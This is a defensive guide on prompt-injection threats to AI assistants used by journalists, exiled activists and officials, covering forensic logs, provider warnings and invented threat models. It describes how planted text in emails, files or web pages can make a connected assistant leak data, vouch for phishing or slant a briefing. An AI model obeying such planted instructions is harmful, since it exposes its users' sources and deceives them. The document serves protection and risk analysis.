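Laboratories often link phone hacking cases by finding the same domain or process name on several victims' devices. The wording of a prompt injection would be a weaker link, because an attacker can change it for each target with almost no effort. The address that receives the stolen data, or the account that sent the email containing the injection, would probably be more useful.

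### Records an investigator would need

The records available to an investigator depend heavily on the type of account. OpenAI's Compliance Platform lets organisations on Enterprise and Edu plans copy records from their ChatGPT workspaces into their own security tools. When the platform launched in 2024, these records included conversations, uploaded files and memory, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI gives more control over ChatGPT Enterprise*. OpenAI added logs of sign-ins and administrators' actions in December 2025. The table compares these records with what someone with a personal account can find herself.

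| Record needed | What it helps establish | Personal ChatGPT account | Enterprise or Edu workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text the assistant read | Whether it contained planted instructions | The original email or file, if she still has it | Uploaded files and some information about connected sources |
| The user's request and the answer | What she actually asked for | Her chat history | Conversations with times |
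| The assistant's actions | Whether it sent, changed or deleted anything | What the chat displays, and traces in other accounts | Records of app use |
| Connector calls, including searches and results | What data the attacker could have obtained | What the chat displays | Records of app use and shared data |
| Memory changes | Whether the attack could affect later chats | The current list of memories | Memory records |
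| Times and sign-ins | The order of events, and whether someone else logged in | The list of active sessions | Time-stamped logs and sign-in records |

An investigator would also want to know which model version and settings the assistant was using.

Even the business records may not be enough. OpenAI promises administrators "detailed visibility" into app usage, shared data and connected sources, but doesn't specify whether the logs keep the exact text of every email or web page the model read. That text is the most important item on the list, because a web page can change after the assistant visits it. Cyberhaven's *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation* says that conversations a user deletes remain available to the organisation for up to 30 days. That is long enough if someone notices the attack within the month, but investigations of phones and accounts have often started much later.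 An organisation can keep its own copies for longer.

OpenAI's announcement describes no equivalent for personal accounts. A freelance reporter can save her chats and photograph her memory list, but she would need OpenAI's help to find out what a connector retrieved in the background.

### How companies warn targets

Many phone investigations start with a warning from a company. Apple has sent threat notifications several times a year since 2021, to users in more than 150 countries in total. An alert appears on the iPhone's lock screen and in Settings, and Apple also sends an email. To check a warning, the user can sign in to her Apple account page, where a genuine one appears at the top. Apple never uses these warnings to ask anyone to click a link, install an app or give a password.

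Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) reports that Apple warned users in 92 countries on 10 April 2024. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the August 2026 round reached 110 countries and a late October round reached 99. Because these figures count countries, they don't show whether more people are receiving warnings. Public posts about the warnings suggest that August was unusual. In Citizen Lab's *'Unprecedented' Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), John Scott-Railton calls the posts' scale and geographic spread "pretty unprecedented".

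One recipient in October was Ragıp Soylu, the Turkey bureau chief of the news outlet Middle East Eye, who said it was his third warning of the year. Costin Raiu, a threat researcher who had checked several recipients' notifications, told Smalley that there were no signs of compromise in the logs so far. The attacks may have failed, or the traces may have disappeared. Apple doesn't explain what triggers a warning, because attackers could use the explanation to avoid detection. Outside examiners therefore start without knowing what triggered it.

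A warning also has to get the target's attention. Stelios Kouloglou doesn't recall seeing any of the three he was sent. Scott-Railton says Apple made its notifications more visible in August 2026, and thinks the number of people coming forward suggests the change is working.

Google and Meta also warn targets, and Amnesty treats a notice from either company as a reason to seek a forensic examination. Fewer figures have been published for these warnings than for Apple's. Google sent warnings about Intellexa to several hundred accounts in December 2025. The best-known figure for Meta is from October 2019, when WhatsApp warned roughly 1,400 users it believed NSO's spyware had affected.

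No AI provider is publicly known to send comparable warnings about attacks through its assistant. OpenAI offers an optional setting for people at risk, called Advanced Account Security. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI rolls out advanced security for ChatGPT accounts* reports that the setting replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys, and that OpenAI recommends it for journalists, elected officials and political dissidents, among others. This makes it much harder for someone else to log in as the user, but it doesn't stop a planted email from misleading the assistant while she is using it.

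Google is well placed to start sending such warnings, because it runs both Gmail and Gemini and already tracks state hacking groups. If one of those groups emailed a reporter instructions meant for Gemini, Google could link the instructions to the group. There is no public record of such a warning. In *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware*, Freedom of the Press Foundation hopes that more companies will start notifying their users, though it is writing about spyware rather than AI.

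A provider would have better grounds for sending a state-attack warning if it already linked the sender to a state group, or if the text was clearly written for one person's mailbox, than if a classifier had only found a planted instruction. Most planted instructions on public websites are untargeted, and a user warned about each one would soon ignore the warnings. Unlike Apple's warnings, the provider's could include some evidence, such as the suspicious message and a list of what the user's assistant did afterwards, without revealing how the provider had identified the sender.

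### The people who follow up

Apple refers people it warns to Access Now's Digital Security Helpline, which is open around the clock. Access Now's *Digital Security Helpline* reports 3,709 requests in 2023, about three times the yearly average between 2014 and 2021. In 82% of the 2023 requests, people were responding to an incident or emergency rather than seeking advice in advance. The total includes hacked accounts and many other problems, so most requests were probably not about spyware.

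Mohammed Al-Maskati, the director of Access Now's helpline, has a team of 25. He told Kriesel, in *Digital security for dangerous times*, that at least six other help desks had disappeared after the US government cut its funding. Access Now takes no US government money, but its funders have had to spread their grants more thinly, and it has frozen hiring. It can also refer cases to fewer organisations. During protests and an internet shutdown in one country, the helpline received 50,000 requests. Gizmodo's *Apple is sending out a huge wave of spyware warnings* reports that a record number of people contacted Access Now after Apple's August warnings.

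New clients may have to wait while the helpline checks who they are. Al-Maskati says some people contact it to try to get into accounts that aren't theirs. The team works in more than ten languages but doesn't use AI to translate or summarise requests, because that would mean sharing private information with the tool. Helpers who investigate prompt injection have another reason to avoid AI tools, since pasting a suspicious email into an assistant would give any planted instructions a further chance to work.

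Amnesty's Security Lab offers forensic help to human rights defenders, activists, journalists and other members of civil society. Citizen Lab, which GIJN's *'Chasing Shadows'* calls a small research group, investigates cases as part of its research. Reporters Without Borders' Digital Security Lab can analyse Intrusion Logging records. An official usually has to rely on her institution's security staff or a government team such as CERT-FR, which is a problem if she suspects her own government.

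Other organisations also help, though their figures measure different things. Open Briefing's *Our impact in 2025* reports 774 calls for assistance that year, six times as many as five years earlier, covering physical, psychological and digital harm. Front Line Defenders' *Annual Report 2025* counts more than 6,000 support activities, including emergency grants and digital security work.

Warnings from AI providers could easily overwhelm these helpers. If a provider with 100 million users warned one in 100,000, it would send 1,000 warnings. If all the recipients contacted Access Now, they would add more than a quarter to its 2023 caseload. Its staff would also need records that only the provider had. Providers that start sending warnings should fund outside helpers and agree with them in advance on how users can share their records.

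### Whether to keep logs

At-risk users have good reason to keep detailed logs, which help investigators, but also good reason to keep none, because the same logs could help a police force, a court or a thief find a reporter's sources.

The main reason to keep logs is that without them, a victim may never learn which source an attack exposed, and so can't warn that person. Laboratories also need evidence to hold attackers to account. But logs are only useful if they last until someone examines them. A 12-month log of Kouloglou's first infection would have expired long before he asked for an examination. Apple's first warning, however, came less than five months after that infection, so if he had kept such a log and acted on the warning, the evidence would still have been there. A year's storage is therefore much more useful to people who receive prompt warnings.

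The case against logging is strongest for AI assistants because their logs can contain so much. Intrusion Logging records that a journalist's phone contacted a website but not which page she read, while a full assistant log might include her questions, her sources' emails and the assistant's summaries of them. If the provider can read the log, a court may be able to order the provider to hand it over. In a business workspace, the employer can read it too. A newspaper's security staff could use ChatGPT's workspace logs to investigate an attack on a reporter, but a hostile newspaper owner could use them to identify her source.

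Intrusion Logging reduces this risk by letting only the user decrypt the log. Google stores the encrypted records but says it can't read them, because the user's account password and screen lock protect the keys. Reporters Without Borders' *Digital Security Lab* says the key stays only on the user's device. According to Google's instructions, though, the user can download and decrypt the logs on any Android device where she has signed in to her account. That helps if police keep the original phone, but it also means she has to protect both the password and the screen lock.

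The encryption is less useful if someone can force the owner to unlock the log. Google warns that the law in some places may require users to hand over decrypted data or their credentials. The log can also reveal websites they visited in Chrome's Incognito mode. Neither users nor Google can delete the log for 12 months, even if users turn the feature off or close their accounts. This keeps an intruder from erasing the evidence, but it also means an activist can't clear the log before crossing a border.

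Someone who mainly fears remote spyware therefore has a strong reason to turn on Intrusion Logging. The decision is harder for someone who expects to be arrested and made to unlock her phone. The log could prove that police had installed something on the phone, but it could also expose up to a year of her browsing history to them. She should discuss this with a helper before turning the feature on, because she can't remove the record afterwards.

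An AI provider could offer a similar log. The user's device would create a pair of keys, one that encrypts records and one that decrypts them, and give the provider only the first. After each task, the provider would encrypt the record and delete its readable copy. A court could then obtain only the encrypted log from the provider, and would need the user's decryption key to read it.

With this design, the model still has to read the text before the provider can encrypt the record, so the user has to trust the provider to delete every other copy. The provider could also no longer search old records for newly recognised attacks, and would have to do more of its checking while the assistant was working.

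A provider could also log only times, connector calls and an identifier for each item the assistant opened, not the text itself. If a reporter later became suspicious, she could use the identifiers to find the original emails in her mailbox and show an investigator only the relevant ones. The log would still reveal when she used the assistant and which accounts it read, and it wouldn't help if the attacker had deleted the email or changed the web page. But a thief who obtained the log without access to her mailbox wouldn't learn what her sources had written.

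## Build a threat model for three people

A threat model is useful only if it leads someone to change how they work. The three people in this section are invented: an investigative reporter with confidential sources, an exiled activist with no IT support, and a ministerial adviser on a managed government account. All the numbers in their setups and exposure counts are illustrative, but the surveys of how people like them use AI are real.

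### How these groups use AI

Most journalists now use AI. When the media company Cision surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets, only a fifth said they didn't use it, down from a third a year earlier (Abramo, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*, 2026). In a representative survey of 1,004 UK journalists, 56% used AI for work at least once a week (Thurman, *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*), and 49% used it for transcription or captioning at least monthly (Price, 2025). Journalists who answered BECID's *AI and OSINT Tool Use Among Journalists* (2026) also used AI to analyse documents, translate and do background research. These tasks can involve giving an AI tool recorded interviews and leaked files, which are among a reporter's most sensitive material.

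Activist groups use AI less, and mostly for research. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil-society groups, reports on 293 responses from its members in *Civil Society Deployment of AI*. About a fifth did not use AI, most often citing a lack of money and technical skill. Just over half of the groups that did use it used it for content creation, data collection and administrative work such as taking meeting notes, managing calendars and drafting emails. Humanitarian workers seem to use AI more. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *January 2026 pulse survey insights* (2026), 75% used AI daily or weekly and 29.8% used AI agents, but only 23.3% reported a formal AI policy.

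Officials often use AI tools their employer did not choose. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries and found that 74% used AI. Among enthusiastic users whose employers provided few tools or little support, 64% had used personal logins and 70% had used AI for work without their manager knowing. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the research. Thomson Reuters's estimate that about 27% of government professionals use unapproved tools is probably a better guide to officials in general.

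These figures show how often people use AI, but not how many have connected it to a mailbox, which matters more for prompt injection. The humanitarian workers' 29.8% is the closest measure, though an "agent" could be anything from a browser helper to a program that sends mail.

### Counting the routes

The same procedure works for all three people:

1. List everything the assistant can read and everything it can do.
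2. Name the worst realistic harm, and who would suffer it.
3. Name the likely adversary and the methods such adversaries have used before.
4. Mark each connector and feature by whether it supplies private data, untrusted content or a way out.
5. Count the routes, change the setup and count again.
6. Write down what the change costs, because people drop protections that cost more than they expected.

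Under Willison's test, data theft requires a source of private data, a source of untrusted content and a way out. The number of possible routes is therefore R = P × U × W, where P, U and W are the numbers of each, in that order. If any of them is zero, there are no routes. A mailbox that the assistant can both read and send from counts once toward each of the three.

The formula also shows why separate assistants help. If two assistants share nothing, the total number of routes is the sum of each one's routes. One assistant with two items of each kind has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes, while two separate assistants with one item of each kind have 1 + 1 = 2 routes in total.

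The count serves as a checklist of routes and doesn't measure the probability of losing data. Someone with 60 routes is not 60 times as likely to lose data as someone with one, because most routes may be very hard to use and an attacker needs only one that works. Like Willison's test, the count covers only theft.

### The investigative reporter

The reporter works for a small newspaper that pays for a business AI account. Her assistant reads and sends her work mail, manages her calendar, and can open and share files in the cloud drive where she keeps interview notes. It also browses the live web and has memory turned on.

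She is investigating a construction company that bribes officials. The worst realistic harm is that the company identifies her source, a civil servant named in an old email, and that he goes to prison. The company can hire phishers, and its friends in the police can seize a phone. The main routes, roughly in order of how much she should worry, are:

- Phishers steal the password to her mail. Attacks of this kind are forensically confirmed.
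- Police seize her phone and copy it, also forensically confirmed.
- A phishing email carries text that makes her assistant vouch for it. Barracuda has observed this in use, but not against a named journalist.
- An email or invitation makes her assistant send out private data. Researchers have demonstrated this.
- A planted instruction in a leaked file slants the assistant's summary. This is inferred from tests on emails.

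The table shows what different changes do to the fourth route.

| Illustrative setup | Private data | Untrusted content | Ways out | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 (mail, calendar, drive, memory) | 4 (mail, calendar, drive, web) | 4 (mail, calendar, drive, web) | 64 |
| Mail disconnected | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Browsing turned off | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Connectors can only read, and browsing uses stored copies | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

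Disconnecting the mailbox, which most people would try first, leaves 27 routes. Removing any single connector doesn't break the chain, because each of the others supplies the same three things. Removing every way out leaves zero routes, assuming the software really blocks them all. Her newspaper's administrator could set this up, since OpenAI lets administrators choose which actions each app may take in Lockdown Mode.

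For this reporter, though, a read-only assistant still has access to too much. A slanted answer could mislead her, and the provider would still process her source's emails. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Using AI safely as a journalist*, a three-part guide, advises journalists to avoid AI agents on any device or network that handles highly sensitive material. It gives the same advice about the AI features built into phones and computers. She therefore disconnects everything and divides her work:

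- For public records, she uses a separate account with no connectors and no memory. It can browse the live web, but it has no private data as long as she gives it none.
- For unpublished drafts that don't identify a source, she uses Lockdown Mode.
- For confidential interviews, she uses transcription software that runs offline on her laptop.
- For mail from sources, and anything that could identify them, she uses no cloud assistant at all.

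The number of routes for stealing data through an assistant falls from 64 to zero. Freedom of the Press Foundation considers the harm from prompt injection in the stand-alone account fairly well contained, but warns that a chatbot could still give false information or link to a phishing site.

She can no longer search years of mail by asking a question, and she has to arrange her own meetings. Her transcription work changes less than she feared. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Should I be concerned about AI transcription tools?*, Martin Shelton estimates that typing up an hour of audio takes three or four hours. He uses an online service for interviews that aren't sensitive and offline software such as OpenAI's Whisper for those that are. Setting up Whisper takes some technical knowledge, but the newspaper only has to do it once per laptop. If she records five hours of interviews a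 week and one of those hours is confidential, only that hour needs the offline tool.

Leaked files are a harder problem because they may be both confidential and hostile. Dekens (2026), in *When the Source Attacks Back*, advises investigators to treat leaked PDFs, spreadsheets and chat archives as untrusted input. He worries less about an obvious failure than about a tidy summary that omits the one post contradicting the rest. Running a model offline keeps the files on her laptop, but an instruction in a file can still mislead the model.

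She can use the model to find relevant pages and then read them herself, but that won't show her what the model left out. Suppose it ignores 300 pages, five of which matter. If she reads 20 of the 300 at random, she has about a 29% chance of finding any of the five. An ordinary keyword search for the names and companies she cares about is a better check, because search software doesn't follow instructions in the files.

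### The exiled activist

The activist fled her country three years ago and now runs a small campaign from abroad. The likely adversary is her home country's security service, which cannot arrest her but can question her family. ECNL (2026) describes this as digital transnational repression, in which states or their proxies use technology to monitor, intimidate or silence people across borders. The worst realistic harm is that the service finds out which relatives send her information.

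She has an Android phone, an old laptop and a free ChatGPT account, which she uses to translate documents and write grant applications. She has given ChatGPT read-only access to her personal mailbox and contacts. Its memory includes her brother's name and town, because she once asked for help with a letter to him.

| Route | Evidence grade | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing for her mail or Signal account | Mail: forensically confirmed. Signal: observed in use. | Passkeys, and regular checks for linked devices |
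| Spyware on her phone | Forensically confirmed | Updates and Google's Advanced Protection |
| Advertising data that shows where she lives and whom she visits | Tracking: demonstrated by researchers. Use by her government: inferred. | Denying apps her location, and resetting her advertising ID |
| Planted instructions that leak her mail through the assistant | Demonstrated by researchers | Lockdown Mode |

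She may not expect advertising data to reveal where she goes. CPJ's *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* describes Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist in exile in Berlin. A free sample of commercial phone data showed her home and other places she had visited. Mostafa worries that the Egyptian authorities may have used such data to track her, but nobody has shown that they did.

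Her assistant has three sources of private data (mail, contacts and memory), two sources of untrusted content (mail and web pages) and one way to send data out (live web access, which includes loading images). That makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 routes. Disconnecting the mailbox would leave 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, because an attacker could still use a web page to try to extract her contacts or memory. Turning off live web access would remove all six routes.

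Lockdown Mode, which is free, closes all six routes and keeps new emails away from the assistant. It leaves the note about her brother in memory, so she should still delete that. The assistant's answers will no longer include current news, which matters to someone following events at home, but she can read the news in her browser.

The Human Rights Foundation, which works with people like her, takes a rival view. Its *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) describes training dissidents to use personal agents, which carry out tasks and contact people for their users. The foundation argues that agents could narrow the gap between governments, which already have publicists, designers and investigators, and dissident groups, most of which have none. It offers a private option in which the model runs in a sealed part of a cloud computer, so the operator cannot read the activist's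 messages.

This option protects her from the provider and from anyone who forces the provider to hand over messages, but not from a planted email. The model in the sealed computer still has to read the email and could follow instructions in it. The foundation's article doesn't cover that problem. An agent that reads her mail, has access to her contacts and can write to strangers meets all three conditions for data theft, whoever runs the computer.

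The foundation also recommends an "organizational brain", which answers questions using staff meetings, weekly updates, Slack channels and publications. Its example is a 20-person democracy group in Turkey. If such a system read only what staff had written and could not send anything, an attacker might have no way to steal data through it. If it also read replies on social media and could email donors, one hostile reply might expose everything the group had discussed that year.

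The foundation is right that someone working alone loses something by refusing all AI. She can get much of the benefit with less risk by running a small model on her own laptop for confidential translations and drafts. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 6* describes a video in which its technical lead teaches an exiled Burmese activist to do this. If the model cannot use the network, it cannot send her data anywhere. It may be slow on old hardware, though, and work poorly in her language. Slightly over a third of the CIVICUS members who didn't use AI cited the lack of models for their languages and contexts. If the model translates badly, she should ask a person she trusts or do without.

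She should never put relatives' names, addresses or travel plans into a cloud assistant, even in Lockdown Mode. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* also advises activists not to give centralised AI providers sensitive information.

### The ministerial adviser

The adviser prepares a trade minister for negotiations. Her department manages her account and has turned off the assistant's memory. Her AI assistant reads her mail, her calendar and the department's shared drive. It also browses the web and can send mail. Every evening, an automatic task turns the day's messages and documents into a draft briefing.

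The worst realistic harm is that the minister makes a concession because of a false figure in that briefing. A foreign intelligence service would have reason to plant the figure, and a company that would profit from the deal might too. Phishing for the adviser's login is still the most likely attack, and its use is forensically confirmed. Researchers have demonstrated that planted text can control the content of a summary, but the use of this attack against an official is only inferred.

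Her assistant has three sources of private data, four of untrusted content and two ways to send data out, which makes 24 routes for theft. If the department stops the assistant from sending mail and limits browsing to stored pages, none of these routes remain. The minister's briefing is no safer, however, because an attacker can deceive the minister without getting data out, as long as outside text can change the briefing and nobody reads the original.

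| Outside text | Can change the briefing now? | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from outside government | Yes | No. The evening task no longer runs. |
| Invitations and attached agendas | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Web pages | Yes | No. The briefing assistant cannot browse. |
| Reports from lobby groups and companies | Yes | Partly. She selects each report and checks the main claims. |

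In this illustration, the changes reduce the count from four to one. She now chooses which documents go into each briefing, and the assistant must link every figure and quotation to its source passage. A colleague checks those passages before the minister sees the briefing. This check catches invented or altered figures, but it may miss an omission, because a missing objection has no passage to check. For the two or three documents that matter most in a negotiation, she should read the originals and not ask for a summary.

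These changes follow much of the advice in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies. The agencies want agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from, and organisations to confirm critical points against several sources. They say the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They also advise keeping actions reversible, so the adviser's assistant can draft a reply, but she has to send it herself.

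The agencies' rule about low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is harder to satisfy, because preparing a minister for negotiations is neither. The evening task runs without anyone asking, so it is clearly the work of an "agent" and breaks the rule. An assistant that summarises one document on request is less clearly an agent, which leaves departments some room for interpretation. To follow the guidance strictly, the adviser should use the assistant only for public material.

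The agencies ask whether the task is sensitive, while Freedom of the Press Foundation asks whether the device or network handles sensitive material. Booking a train on a laptop full of source notes would pass the agencies' test but fail the foundation's. The foundation's test suits the reporter better because the harm from a planted instruction depends on what the assistant can access, even if the original request was harmless. However, the agencies also say that nobody should give an agent broad access to sensitive data, which narrows the difference.

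If the assistant saves the adviser 20 minutes on each of five reports and checking each one takes 12, the adviser keeps 40 of the 100 minutes. Many officials would lose little in practice because AI saves them little time. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* reports that only about 26% of UK civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week.

### Three common mistakes

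One mistake is to rely on being careful. Being careful doesn't help with an email that only the assistant has read, and even a very attentive person misses things. If the adviser spots 95% of manipulated summaries and receives 20 over a year, she has a 36% chance of catching them all (0.95^20), assuming each is equally hard to spot. Removing the assistant's access to the source of such text works even when she is tired.

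Another is to protect the assistant while the phone or account stays weak. Suppose the activist has a 10% chance this year of losing her mail to phishing and a 1% chance of losing it through her assistant. If the two are independent, her total risk is 10.9%. Disconnecting the assistant lowers the total to 10%, while a passkey that cuts the phishing risk to 1% lowers it to about 2% with the assistant still connected. These percentages are invented, but phishing is much more common than attacks through an assistant, so she should secure the account first.

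The basics are in NCSC's *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024), which tells people to protect their accounts and replace phones and laptops that are no longer supported. Wired-Gov's *NCSC warns of messaging app targeting* also recommends passkeys and, on personal accounts, disappearing messages. The adviser has to be careful with disappearing messages because the NCSC notes that officials may have a duty to keep records.

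A phone can also expose a source without being hacked. The journalist Jack Poulson told CPJ about meeting a source who worked for a location-tracking company. The source panicked and stopped talking to him after realising that the company could probably work out from their phones that they had spoken. No assistant setting would have prevented this, so the reporter and her source should leave their phones elsewhere when they meet.

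People also forget that other people's assistants can read what they send. Suppose the reporter emails her source's name to four colleagues, three of whom have connected an assistant to their mail. Disconnecting hers reduces the number of assistants that can read the name from four to three. AI note-takers create the same problem in meetings, because one participant can put everyone's words into an assistant. The newsroom needs a shared rule, and the simplest is to keep source names out of email and ban AI note-takers from meetings about sources.

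The source may also use an AI assistant. In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, Halgand-Mishra, who directs the whistleblower support group The Signals Network, writes that several people recently came to the group because ChatGPT had recommended it. She worries about how much they told the chatbot first, and advises anyone considering a disclosure to stay away from chatbots. The reporter should pass on that advice in her first conversation with a source and ask what the source has already typed into one. A newspaper could also put the advice on its tips page, where people might read it before they write anything down.

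### Who has to act

None of the three can make all these changes alone. Only the newspaper's administrator can make connectors read-only for the whole newsroom, and only the adviser's department can change how her assistant works.

Employers should start with a written policy. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Time to update your newsroom AI safety policies* recommends listing the kinds of information that staff must keep out of each category of AI tool, because products change too often to list individually. The policy can allow exceptions, such as transcribing a confidential interview on the reporter's own laptop. It should also state what technical support, training and money staff can expect. The South Korean guidelines excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society group releases first generative AI guidelines for activists* make a similar case, because an organisation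 will probably face problems it can't control if each activist chooses tools individually.

A ban without a usable alternative may drive people to their own accounts. The European Commission's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), which drew on interviews with 31 people, found that civil servants often used commercial tools outside official channels. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they support the general pattern in Public First's survey. The adviser's department should therefore give her an approved assistant for public material and tell her what to keep out of it. Paid accounts may also have better terms on data use. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation, Google appears not to train its models on data that Gemini handles in paid Workspace plans, but may do so with data from personal accounts.

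Managers may add to the risk by urging staff to use AI. Freedom of the Press Foundation regularly hears of organisations, including newsrooms, whose leaders do this. A reporter who disconnects her AI assistant to protect a source shouldn't have to explain to her editor why she is working more slowly.

The activist has no employer, so her funders have to provide much of the support an employer would. The NCSC tells people who click on something suspicious to report it to their organisation's IT support, even if it happened on a personal device, but she has nobody to report it to. A grant could pay for a supported phone, security keys, a laptop that can run a local model and a few hours of technical help a month. Funders seldom see this as part of the work. One Pakistani group told CIVICUS that most available grants go to direct programme delivery rather than technology. Funders should also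 not require grantees to use AI note-takers or shared AI workspaces for reporting.

Providers control what a personal user can choose. The reporter's administrator can exempt particular apps from Lockdown Mode, but the activist can't, even though she is at greater risk than most employees. If OpenAI gave her that option, she could let the assistant use her calendar without also restoring its access to her mailbox. Providers should also make new connectors read-only by default, so that an assistant can send or share only after its user has deliberately allowed it.

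Governments have to protect their own staff, and some also advise people outside government. *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals*, from New Zealand's NCSC, is meant for senior public servants and advisers in sensitive fields, but also for people with a prominent role in a diaspora. Other governments could also include exiles in their guidance. Some exiles won't trust any government, so publicly funded independent helplines would probably reach more of them.

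Only governments can do much about the trade in location data. The activist can deny an app her location, but she can't make a broker delete what it has already sold. CPJ cites a June 2026 study that found "significant legal gaps and ambiguities" in how European and US law covers this data. Until legislators close those gaps, her government may be able to buy a record of her movements without attacking her phone, her accounts or her assistant.
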